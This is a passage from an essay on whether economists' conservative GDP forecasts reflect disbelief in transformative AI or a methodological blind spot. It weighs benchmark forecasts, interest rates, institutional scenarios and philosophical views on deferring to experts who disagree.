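A fourth result is disputed. In February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of prediction, by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with them by that summer. However, the benchmark's human forecasts date from 2024, and comparing them with forecasts on new questions depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions,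 objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many questions favour whoever can process the most data. Its *Not So Fast* adds that AI has not matched its forecasters in its work for clients, but calls the sample small. Since the February forecasts were about AI beating superforecasters rather than drawing level, the dates of 2028 and 2030 could still prove right.

People with short timelines have done somewhat better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected machines that outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also close on a test of machine-learning research, but too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%) and slightly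 too high on a programming test. But these were one-year forecasts, which are easier than the three-year forecasts of 2022. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were also no more accurate than the rest, so the results do little to support the shortest timelines.

Economists who underestimate AI's test scores may still be right about GDP. A test measures a narrow skill that developers often work directly on improving, and a score can rise from almost nothing to nearly perfect in two years. GDP adds up everything an economy produces, most of which changes slowly. To get from a test score to a growth rate, a forecaster has to estimate how fast firms will adopt AI and which tasks will hold back the rest, and AI experts have no special record of predicting either.

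A large error in forecasting AI companies' revenue can be too small to notice in GDP growth. Epoch AI's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, so even these enthusiasts were too low by almost half. But $30.4 billion is only about 0.1% of US GDP, and a growth forecaster who made the same mistake would not have noticed it in the year's growth. If revenue kept multiplying nearly fivefold a year, as it did in 2025, such errors would soon show up in GDP growth, because revenue would exceed 10% of US GDP after three more years.

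The errors about capability weaken one part of the case for trusting the institutions. If specialists who follow AI closely are surprised within months, economists who rely on them will probably be late to learn that a system can do most cognitive work.

Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast growth directly. Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasts with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that world output would rise by more than 15% in any year before 2100, while the median expert gave 19%. Superforecasters did worse on the AI tests, but the institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so those results give little reason to dismiss the lower figure.

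The superforecasters gave their low figure for growth even though they seem to have expected very capable AI this century. They put a 75% chance on the philosopher Nick Bostrom declaring by 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. But when a follow-up survey defined general intelligence as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a change just as profound, they put the chance of it by 2070 at only 13%.

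However, their growth figures are rough. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100, even though the later date allows 30 more years for it to happen.

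## Observations that would tell the two readings apart

Past forecasting errors show how institutions tend to behave before a break in trend, but they can't show whether the economists behind the 2026 forecasts privately ruled out explosive growth or had no way to include it. Five kinds of observation could help answer that question.

| Observation | Expected if the economists disbelieve | Expected if methods or conventions hide it | How well it separates the readings |
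|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios outside the central projection | Explosive growth appears, with low odds and reasons | It is missing, or appears without odds | Moderately |
| Official texts on explosive growth | They answer the argument | They ignore it or set it aside | Moderately |
| Anonymous probabilities from forecasting staff | Nearly all very low | Many well above zero | Very well |
| Long-term real interest rates | Low, if investors doubt it too | Possibly high while forecasts stay ordinary | Well if clearly high, less well if low |
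| Growth and productivity to 2030 | Ordinary | Ordinary or extraordinary | Poorly before about 2030 |

### Scenarios outside the central projection

The best-known example is a chart of US output per person from 1870 to 2050 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, which Wynne and Derr wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. After 2024 the line splits into four. One branch continues at the historical growth rate of about 1.9% a year, and another is slightly steeper. A third shoots upwards after a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and eventually produces everything people need. The fourth drops to zero because machines have wiped people out. According to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, the article dates from June 2025, and Wynne and Derr revised it in November.

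Wynne and Derr gave no probabilities. They dismissed both extremes in a sentence, saying that little empirical evidence supports putting much weight on either. They thought it more reasonable to assume that AI would add 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. Goldman Sachs gave a range of 0.3 to 3 points, with a median of 1.5, and Wynne and Derr did not explain why they chose the lowest figure.

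This is open disbelief, so it supports the disbelief reading. But the reason given is weak, because a future singularity might not have left any signs yet.

In the IMF's regular outlook for January 2026, the optimistic AI scenario added 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term (Financial News, 2026). A month earlier, the IMF had held a workshop with Korinek's research initiative at the University of Virginia, where about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts worked through two far more radical scenarios. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

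Both scenarios assume that AI will match human experts within five years and be technically able to do most cognitive and physical work by the early 2030s. This is transformative AI in the capability sense, on the timelines that the heads of AI companies give. The scenarios differ in how quickly people adopt it. In one, licensing rules, job protection and public hostility slow adoption, and in 2027 investors begin to doubt the companies that borrowed to build data centres. In the other, AI spreads through every sector, robots build more robots, and employers come to see human workers as optional.

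Participants expected growth to rise in both scenarios, and to rise more with fast adoption. But Barhoumi and colleagues report no growth rates, so it is unclear whether participants had 4% or 30% in mind. They also attach no probability to either scenario or to the assumption about AI's abilities, which they describe as preparation for events outside the usual range.

IMF staff wrote in a note that policymakers cannot confidently assume any single baseline for AI. Six months later, in October, the IMF published its usual central projection and a modest optimistic scenario for AI. Outsiders could not have guessed from these figures that some IMF staff had thought carefully about machines that do most human work. That favours the blind-spot reading, though the note carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the IMF's.

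The scenarios in the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) run for 50 years, so a short horizon cannot explain the gap. Productivity growth averages 1.4% a year in the baseline. In the high-productivity scenario it is about 0.4 percentage points faster, which makes the British economy almost 17% larger than the baseline by 2075–76. In the low-productivity scenario, the economy is about 35% smaller than the baseline.

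The OBR discusses AI and cites estimates that it could add from under 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year. But it based both alternative scenarios on past eras, and the high one takes its TFP growth from the decades before the 2008 crisis. British history contains no explosive growth, so economists who take their best case from it will not project any, whatever they think of AI. This is strong evidence of a blind spot in the method. However, an innocent explanation for leaving out explosive growth is that the OBR wrote the report to warn about unsustainable debt, and a government whose economy was growing by 30% a year would have little trouble with its debts.

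The Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026 that it was running scenario analysis and simulations of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). These tests focus on herding, in which many AI trading agents make the same move at once. A financial regulator would want to study herding whether or not its forecasters expected explosive growth, so the tests do not help tell the two readings apart.

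### Whether official texts answer the argument

The most revealing official text is the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The Council, which advises the US president, accepts that AI able to perform all human tasks would bring explosive growth, and cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which such machines replace labour and the economy grows by at least 45% a year. It also notes that five leading AI companies are trying to build general or superhuman AI. But it excludes such AI from its analysis, which covers only "narrow" or "specialized" systems.

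All the estimates the Council collects, except Hanson's, assume that AI can only partly replace workers. They put the total gain in output at about 1% to 45%, mostly over about ten years, whereas Hanson's estimate is 45% growth in a single year.

The Council gives no probability that general AI will arrive and does not call it unlikely. Treating its range as a forecast of everything AI might do would be the mistake that the blind-spot reading describes. The Council may have thought general AI remote, but nothing in the report shows that it did. It also works for an administration that promotes AI, so it may be more willing than a central bank to mention explosive growth.

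Barhoumi and colleagues answer part of the argument. They list energy shortages, work that requires physical presence, and the difficulty of reorganising firms. They also describe a model that divides the economy into work that can be done remotely and work that must be done in person. When AI takes over the first kind, displaced workers crowd into the second, where a fixed stock of buildings and machines limits how much they can add. They conclude from this that explosive growth is unlikely without a major structural change. They are less definite about AI that speeds up AI research, and allow that growth could be either bounded or explosive, depending on how strong the feedback is.

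Speaking in Sheffield in May 2026, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called AI the likely next "general-purpose technology", a term for inventions such as electricity that change many industries, and warned that the gains might take time (Bailey, 2026). He observed that a new model now lasts three or four months before another replaces it (Bruce, 2026, *BoE's Bailey says AI productivity boost may take time to emerge*, Reuters). But he said this did not show how quickly AI would affect productivity, which he called "an open question".

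A month later the Bank of England held a conference whose title began with "Transformative AI" (Gambacorta 2026, slides for *Heterogeneity in the effects of AI across countries*). Its programme lists a keynote on long-term growth prospects. Slides by Korinek describe the feedback loops that could drive a take-off and the signs to look for, including rapid progress in sciences other than AI and a fall in the value of cognitive work.

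So central bankers have heard the case for explosive growth, which rules out a blind spot caused by ignorance. They may still know the argument and have no place for it in a forecast. The missing probabilities are only weak evidence of this, because institutions seldom put odds on any scenario. Suppose a reader starts out undecided between the two readings, and thinks such texts would lack odds 80% of the time if conventions were hiding the economists' views and 50% of the time if the economists disbelieved the argument. Her confidence in a blind spot would then rise from 50% to about 62%.

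### Asking the forecasters anonymously

An anonymous survey of the staff who produce the forecasts would distinguish the two readings better than any of these texts. No institution appears to have published one. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels include economists, but their views are only indirect evidence of what the people who write the IMF's and OBR's outlooks think.

Participants in the IMF's workshop spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and the Federal Reserve's board was among the organisations represented. The organisers could have asked participants for probabilities, but Barhoumi and colleagues report no such figures.

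Asking economists two questions would be enough to tell the readings apart. The first is how likely AI is to be able to do most cognitive work by 2031. The second is how likely growth is to exceed 15% in some year before 2036 if AI can do that work. Two economists could give the same central projection even if one answered 5% and 2%, which implies a 0.1% chance of explosive growth by that route, and the other answered 40% and 25%, which implies a 10% chance.

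If nearly all the staff gave answers like the first economist's, the blind-spot reading would be much weaker, because the published forecast would match what they believe. If a third of them answered like the second, people could no longer cite the forecasts as evidence of disbelief. The answers would also help distinguish doubts about AI from doubts about the economy. Someone who answered 60% and 1% would have short AI timelines but a conservative view of growth, so her forecast would not be evidence against transformative AI in the capability sense.

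### What investors expect

Investors don't have to publish a median forecast, and they lose money if they ignore an unlikely but enormous event. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2025), which Barhoumi and colleagues cite, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that investors who expected transformative AI would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates before any extra growth appeared.

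The reasoning starts with why people save. Someone who expects to be many times richer in ten years has little reason to go without things today, so she saves less and borrows more. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has little reason to save either. In both cases borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract savings. A standard formula expresses this as:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is expected growth in people's spending, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *δ* is zero and *θ* is 1, the real interest rate is 3% with growth of 2% and 31% with growth of 30%.

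Unlike a median forecast, interest rates respond to small probabilities of much faster growth. Suppose spending will grow by 2% a year for the next five years, after which there is some chance that growth jumps to 30%. After ten years people would be 1.2 times as rich as now without the jump and 4.1 times as rich with it. When *θ* is 1, the value of an extra pound falls in proportion to how rich they are. Weighting the values in the two cases by their probabilities gives the return investors would require on a ten-year bond.

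| Chance that 30% growth begins in five years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 7.6% |

Barhoumi and colleagues find only limited evidence in current real rates that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon. British figures are consistent with this finding. The OBR calculates that in early 2026 investors accepted a real return of less than ¼% on government bonds maturing in late 2028, about 1¾% on those maturing in 2040, and roughly 2% on later ones. Investors who thought a boom likely by 2028 would have demanded a higher return on the 2028 bonds.

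The longer bonds are harder to interpret because nobody knows what they would have paid without AI. If they would have paid 2% anyway, investors are ignoring explosive growth. If they would have paid about 0.4%, a return of 2% is consistent with something like the 20% chance in the table. The formula cannot settle this, because it predicts 3% even with no chance of a boom, which is more than the bonds actually pay. It is more useful for interpreting changes in rates than their level.

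In 2026 several other forces were also moving rates. Alliance News' *AI 'critical' for faster growth in UK economy, says BoE's Bailey* (2026) reported that British inflation had reached 2.9% in July after the Iran war raised energy prices, and that the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, was suggesting US rates might have to rise. Reuters reported that they had risen by September and that policymakers were projecting another increase before the end of the year. The OBR warns that the amount a government owes may also affect demand for its bonds, and British debt has grown unusually fast over the past two decades. The average interest rate on that debt, before adjusting for inflation, rose from about ½% during the pandemic to 4½% in 2025, far more than the 1.6 points that a 20% chance of explosive growth adds in the table.

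The pattern of a rise in interest rates would help to identify its cause. Central banks mainly affect short-term rates. Fear of inflation raises yields on ordinary bonds more than on inflation-linked ones, and worry about public debt raises yields most for the most indebted governments. If long-term inflation-linked rates rose together across the rich countries, especially just after striking results in AI, expected growth would be a better explanation. A large rise of that kind, with official forecasts still at 2%, would be strong evidence for the blind-spot reading, because investors would be risking money on a possibility that the forecasts omit.

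Low interest rates are weaker evidence that investors doubt transformative AI is near. Investors read the IMF's outlook too, so their doubts partly come from it. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down even as a transformation approached. And an investor who expects very capable AI in 2029 but slow adoption afterwards has no reason to demand a high return. High share prices for AI companies are not decisive either, since a few firms can make very large profits in an economy that grows by 2%.

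### Economic markers to 2030

US output per hour rose 2.8% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to BMO, a Canadian bank, although the gains slowed in the second half of those 12 months. That is close to the rate of the late 1990s, so an ordinary technology boom could produce it, and so could a single good year.

Investment is rising faster, but it reflects what companies hope AI will do. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that AI investment raised US output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and concludes that this seems to rule out the lowest estimates of AI's effect. But those estimates, such as Acemoglu's, concern how much more people will produce by using AI. The 1.3% comes from building and equipping data centres, which adds to output whether or not the centres prove useful.

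Growth outside AI construction is therefore more informative. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, explains that researchers at the St. Louis Fed divide AI's contribution to GDP growth into information-processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction. Subtracting these leaves growth in the rest of the economy, where AI's benefits to its users should appear. The US economy grew at an annual rate of about 1.6% in the first half of 2025, so subtracting the Council's 1.3 percentage points leaves about 0.3. The true remainder was larger, because imported equipment does not count towards US output, but there was still no sign of a boom elsewhere.

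The range of possible results is much wider by 2030. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, model three paths. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. These figures call for some caution because Anthropic sells AI, but people can check them within a few years.

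Such a path would barely be visible in 2027. Suppose AI's share of cognitive work doubles every year and reaches 50% in 2030. Suppose also that cognitive work is a third of the economy, as Jones and Tonetti estimate, and that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and displaced workers do not move to other tasks, as in the earlier example.

| Year | AI's share of cognitive work | Extra growth with immediate adoption (points) | Extra growth with a two-year lag (points) |
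|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2028 | 12.5% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 2029 | 25% | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 2030 | 50% | 10.0 | 2.2 |

With a two-year lag, AI adds 0.3 points in 2027, which energy prices or a data revision could easily hide. A system that first becomes able to do most cognitive work in 2029 cannot raise output in 2027. If ordinary growth in 2027 is 95% likely when such a system is coming in 2029 and 98% likely when it is not, observing ordinary growth should lower a 20% estimate of the system's arrival in 2029 to about 19.5%. The Council of Economic Advisers similarly considers TFP a poor early indicator, because the productivity gains of the 1990s came largely from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s.

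Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder for either side to explain away the results. The thresholds below are judgements. They are high because even Britain's fastest era of productivity growth, from 1946 to 1973, averaged only 3¾% a year. Most must be met for two years, so that a rebound from a recession does not count.

| Marker | Would embarrass the institutions | Would embarrass people who expect both short timelines and quick growth |
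|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth | Above 5% for two years running | Never above 3% through 2030 |
| US growth outside AI construction | Above 6% for two years running | About 2% every year through 2030 |
| AI investment | Nothing on its own | A collapse before 2029 because customers will not pay |
| Growth after AI can do half of cognitive work | Above 10% within two years | Below 4% three years later |

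The last row matters most for the dispute over bottlenecks because it tests the economists' reasoning about growth separately from anyone's forecast of AI. Every result in the right-hand column, except perhaps the collapse in investment, is consistent with the view of short-timeline forecasters who expect slow economic effects. It would count against their view if no system could do most cognitive work by 2031.

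An economic boom would show that the forecasts were wrong but not why, because it would surprise economists who had sincerely ruled one out as much as those whose methods had kept them from seeing it coming. The timing of forecast revisions would be better evidence. The Council of Economic Advisers recommends watching AI companies' output and research spending, which move years before productivity does. If both kept multiplying through 2028 while AI took over whole occupations, forecasters who had considered a transformation and doubted it would raise their projections for the early 2030s or explain which bottleneck they still expected to limit growth. If forecasters did neither until GDP itself had jumped, the blind-spot reading would be the better description of their earlier forecasts.

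## How much weight a short-timeline forecaster should give these forecasts

Most of the evidence that would settle the dispute won't be available before about 2030. Until then, a short-timeline forecaster has to decide how far to trust economists who disagree with her. She could defer to them because they know more about growth, or rely on her own reasoning because she has studied AI more closely.

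### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests looking at five things: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson usually can't check the arguments herself, but she can see whether one side keeps answering the other's arguments without getting a reply. Goldman treats this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the side giving the answers has more expertise. By that test, Erdil and Besiroglu, who reply to nine objections, do better than the Dallas Fed article that dismisses a singularity in one sentence. They have no such advantage over Clancy, or over Jones and Tonetti, who argue their side at length.

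Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because non-specialists can eventually check whether a specialist's prediction was right. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there on that day will know. Many forecasts of AI test scores and decades of ordinary growth forecasts can already be checked this way, but nobody has a track record of predicting how fast an economy grows once AI can do most cognitive work.

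### Moving towards people who disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have roughly equal evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2018) argues in *Epistemology of disagreement* that we should often become much less confident when other competent people disagree with us.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a precise version of this, called the equal weight view. Suppose that before thinking a question through, you would give yourself a 50% chance of being right if you and a friend ended up disagreeing. Once you do disagree, you should still give yourself a 50% chance, however convincing you find your own reasoning.

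In his argument, you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a series of horse races and sometimes disagree about who won. You never learn the official results. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right in each disagreement, then after many of them you could conclude that your friend had made most of the mistakes and was the worse judge. That would be absurd, since you had learned only that she disagreed with you. A short-timeline forecaster makes the same mistake if she counts every economist's doubt about explosive growth as an error and then cites those errors as a reason to ignore economists.

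The equal weight view doesn't require her to treat everyone as a peer. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the care of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. But if the two agreed on most other political and ethical questions, Ann might have to change her view of abortion substantially. Economists and AI forecasters are closer to this second case when they discuss growth, because they use many of the same models and disagree mainly about what to put into them.

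Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that equal weighting leaves out the evidence on which people based their opinions. He distinguishes this first-order evidence from higher-order evidence, which includes the fact that a competent person reached a particular conclusion from it. He thinks both matter and that their relative importance varies. If you work out that each diner owes $43 and your friend says $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can ignore her answer. But a mathematician with a correct proof should still lose some confidence if every colleague who checks it independently says it is wrong.

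A short-timeline forecaster should give other people's opinions more weight on growth after AI can do most cognitive work than on AI capabilities. The direct evidence about capabilities is fairly rich, since anyone can read the test results or try the systems, while the direct evidence about growth consists of models and loose historical parallels.

Kelly also likens two people who disagree to two thermometers that give different readings. You should trust them equally unless you can open them and find that one is faulty. Readers of a central projection of 2.3% can't see what its makers think of explosive growth, so on AI it is like a thermometer they can't open. They can inspect Jones and Tonetti's paper, and anyone who thinks its elasticity of 0.3 is too low can change it and recalculate.

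Philosophers disagree about how much higher-order evidence should change our beliefs and, according to *More hope for conciliationism*, about whether it should change them at all.

### Modesty and when to abandon it

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that in most cases people should put the consensus of experts ahead of their own convictions. He uses day trading to show the danger of relying on intuition. A beginner may have a good argument for buying a share, but most day traders lose money, and many of them had good arguments too.

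Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, attacked this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. One of his main examples is the Bank of Japan. Economics bloggers had convinced him that it was keeping money too tight and greatly reducing the country's growth. He thought an outsider could be right about this because the bank's leaders gained little personally from getting policy right. Traders, by contrast, can make money by correcting a mispriced share, so outsiders rarely find one.

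Yudkowsky's test gives some reason to doubt published growth forecasts, because an IMF economist who correctly predicted explosive growth would gain far less than a trader who did. The test applies less well to academic economists, who can build a career on a surprising result. Yudkowsky was also siding with some economists against others, which is easier to justify than disagreeing with nearly all of them.

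Lewis recommends deferring to an idealised consensus of knowledgeable people, so a modest forecaster still has to decide whose knowledge is relevant. Economists are the relevant experts on growth, but AI researchers are a better choice on capabilities. In a late 2023 survey, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Deferring to them would lengthen many short timelines, although the survey is three years old and experts have mostly underestimated AI's progress since.

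### Who is an expert on what

Deference can be partial. Elga describes a weather forecaster whose judgement he trusts completely. She gives a 5% chance of rain, but she doesn't know that he has been seeding the clouds. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than her 5%.

A short-timeline forecaster who thinks she has better evidence about AI is in a similar position. She can reject an economist's overall growth forecast, which depends partly on how soon he expects very capable AI, and still defer to him on what would happen to growth *if* AI could do most cognitive work. This means splitting her forecast into two factors:

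P(capability and explosive growth) = P(capability) × P(explosive growth, given capability)

The split works only if the economist imagines the same AI as she does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that most economists do. In his LessWrong post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he argues that economists learn one set of intuitions about labour and another about capital, and that both mislead them about AI that could replace people entirely. Companies could manufacture such AI as they do other machines, but it would also do what workers do, including starting projects and inventing things. He thinks economists reject the consequences because past automation never looked like that. He says he has seen this in prominent professors and in specialists on automation.

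Two economists who replied to Byrnes's post agreed with him. One, a professor, said colleagues usually assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool. But economists who read LessWrong are not a random sample of the profession. Another commenter thought the real disagreement was over whether superintelligence is plausible within about a decade, which most academics in any field doubt, and added that a growing group of economists takes transformative AI seriously. Byrnes answered that anyone who really expected superintelligence within 50 years would already think and live differently, so the date could not be the main issue.

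If he is right, an economist's low estimate of growth after very capable AI may be an estimate of growth with a better chatbot. That is a reason to describe the AI carefully before asking, but not to ignore economists who have plainly understood the question. Clancy, for example, debated the effects of AI that could do most or all human tasks and still gave only a 10–20% chance of explosive growth.

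### A worked example

A forecaster might give a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most cognitive work within five years, and a 60% chance that explosive growth will soon follow if it can. Her joint probability would be 30%. If economists put the same two probabilities at 14% and 5%, their joint probability would be 0.7%. All four figures are illustrative. The 5% is lower than Clancy's estimate, but his had no deadline.

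| How she treats the economists | Capability | Explosive growth, given capability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Equal weight on growth only | 50% | 32.5% | 16% |
| Equal weight on both factors | 32% | 32.5% | 10% |
| Full deference on growth only | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Full deference on both factors | 14% | 5% | 0.7% |

Her joint probability and the economists' differ by a factor of about 43. Their capability estimates differ by a factor of 3.6 and their growth estimates by a factor of 12, so in this example they disagree most about growth, the subject economists know best. If she gives the economists' growth estimate the same weight as her own, her joint probability falls by nearly half, while her AI timelines stay the same.

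She could reasonably choose other weights. If she gives the economists only a quarter of the weight on growth, because part of that question is about engineering, her joint probability falls to 23%. If she gives them three-quarters, it falls to 9%.

These calculations are also rough because more than one method could count as giving equal weight. Averaging the two joint probabilities directly gives 15%, but averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives 10%. Elga says that his view doesn't generally amount to simple averaging. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the “Equal Weight View”?*, show that the most obvious ways of making the view precise conflict with Bayesian reasoning.

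*Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) shows that the order of the steps can matter too. Suppose new evidence is four times as likely if very capable AI would cause explosive growth as if it would not. If the forecaster averages 60% and 5% and then updates on the evidence, she gets 66%. If she and the economists each update first and she then averages the results, she gets 52%. Neither figure is obviously right, so she shouldn't read much into a difference of a few points.

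### Why ten institutions are not ten witnesses

Because the institutions share data and methods, agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasters. Goldman explains why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, learning that a thousand followers share it gives you no further evidence, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

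What matters is whether the second person would be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when he is wrong. For growth forecasts, this means multiplying the likelihood ratio from the IMF's forecast by a second ratio:

P(OECD conservative | IMF conservative, T) / P(OECD conservative | IMF conservative, not T)

Suppose that, given a conservative IMF forecast, the OECD's forecast has a 99% chance of also being conservative if transformative AI is near and a 99.5% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for the OECD's forecast is then about 0.995. For the reader who leaned towards the blind-spot reading, the IMF's forecast had already lowered the probability that transformative AI is near from 20% to 18.7%. The OECD's would lower it by less than another 0.1 percentage points.

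In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. Copying can carry some information, because people choose whom to copy. If an OECD economist adopted an IMF estimate only after checking it for mistakes, her agreement would be some evidence for the estimate, as Goldman accepts, but weaker evidence than if she had reached the same estimate from separate data.

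A formula from statistics gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose that *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The average of the forecasts then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasts:

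*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With ten institutions and a correlation of 0.8, this is 10/8.2, or about 1.2.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number from ten forecasts | Most that any number of forecasts could give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The 0.8 is an assumption. An and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between the IMF's errors and those of private forecasters, but those were errors about ordinary growth. Nobody has measured the correlation between institutions' errors about AI, though it is probably high because their methods have so much in common.

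The difference is large for the earlier reader who leaned towards disbelief. A single forecast lowered his probability of near-term transformative AI from 20% to 9.5%. If ten institutions count as 1.2 independent ones, he can roughly raise his likelihood ratio of 0.42 to the power of 1.2, which gives a probability of about 8%. If he treated all ten as independent, his probability would fall to about 0.004%.

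### The same discount for short-timeline forecasters

People with short timelines also share sources. Many of them extrapolate METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, so if that measure overstates what AI can do in a real job, their forecasts will all be too early. They read one another's scenarios, and many know or have worked with one another. People who already expected powerful AI soon were also more likely to join an AI company or a forecasting group. If the correlation between their errors were 0.6, fifty of them would count as about 1.6 independent forecasters.

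Kelly takes an example of this from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Almost all the Oxford-trained philosophers of Cohen's generation thought there was an important distinction between statements true by meaning alone and other true statements. Most of those who studied at Harvard, where the leading thinker rejected the distinction, rejected it too. Cohen could not believe that the two groups had separately reasoned their way to their teachers' opinions. Kelly points out that following a good teacher may well make a student more reliable, but the student's opinion still adds no evidence beyond the teacher's.

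Kelly notes that if two people would respond to the same evidence in the same way, their agreement should count as one piece of evidence. This holds even if they have never met. It may apply to software engineers who have all watched AI take over much of their own work, and to economists who all learned growth theory from the same textbooks.

Forecasters' interests are a further reason for caution. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. The heads of AI companies raise money from investors who expect AI to transform the economy, and many of their staff own shares. Forecasters at non-profit groups have no such stake, but they may find it easier to attract funding and attention if transformative AI seems close. Goldman warns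 that a whole research community can exaggerate its evidence to outsiders for reasons like these, and that a layperson will struggle to notice. A company head's forecast therefore deserves less weight than the same forecast from someone with nothing to gain, though this doesn't show that short timelines are wrong.

The discount also applies to the forecaster's own opinion. If she took her 60% mostly from colleagues, her view and theirs together count as little more than one independent opinion, and so do the economists' forecasts. Giving the two groups equal weight on growth is therefore a sensible starting point, whichever group is larger.

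### Counting the same evidence twice

Before the forecaster averages her 60% with the economists' 5%, she needs to know whether her 60% already reflects their arguments. She may have started at 80% and come down after reading economists on bottleneck tasks. In that case, averaging 60% with 5% counts part of their case twice and gives 32.5%, while averaging from her original 80% gives 42.5%.

Kelly once thought that another person's belief should hardly change your mind if you already have all the evidence behind it. He later decided that it usually should change your mind, because it may show that you have misjudged the evidence. So a short-timeline forecaster who has read the economists' arguments can still move towards their view, but by less than if she had never considered those arguments.

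Lewis suggests keeping two figures: a probability "by my lights", based on one's own reading of the evidence, and a probability all things considered, which also allows for what others think. He recommends that people generally publish the first, because a reader who wants to combine several opinions needs them before they have been mixed. If our forecaster publishes 32.5% after averaging with the economists' 5%, a reader who averages in the 5% again gets about 19% and unintentionally gives the economists three-quarters of the weight.

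A forecaster who lowers her probability of near-term transformative AI because of the IMF's outlook, and lowers it again because interest rates are low, is counting some of the same evidence twice, since investors read the outlook too.

### A large update or almost none

The case for a large update is strongest for someone who knows a lot about AI and little about economics. She has seen the systems improve, and she assumes that growth will follow because her friends assume it. She has no record of predicting growth, and there is too little first-order evidence for her to be confident in her own reading of it. The economists' main doubts, about construction, regulation and how slowly firms change, don't depend on AI being weak. She should give the economists' view of growth at least as much weight as her own, which would take her joint probability from 30% to 16% or lower.

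Someone else could give the same 30% and have good reason to barely change it. He has worked through the growth models, tried different elasticities, allowed for shortages of chips and power, and already lowered his estimate because of what economists say. He has also found that many of the economists who still disagree with him are imagining AI that remains a tool. He would learn very little from another IMF forecast of 2.3%. The likelihood ratio of 0.92 from the blind-spot example would lower his 30% to 28%, and even that is too large a change if he expected the forecast.

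Most short-timeline forecasters are probably somewhere in between. They should change their growth forecasts much more in response to an economist's considered answer about growth after very capable AI than in response to any number of central projections. Neither gives them much reason to change their forecasts of AI capabilities.

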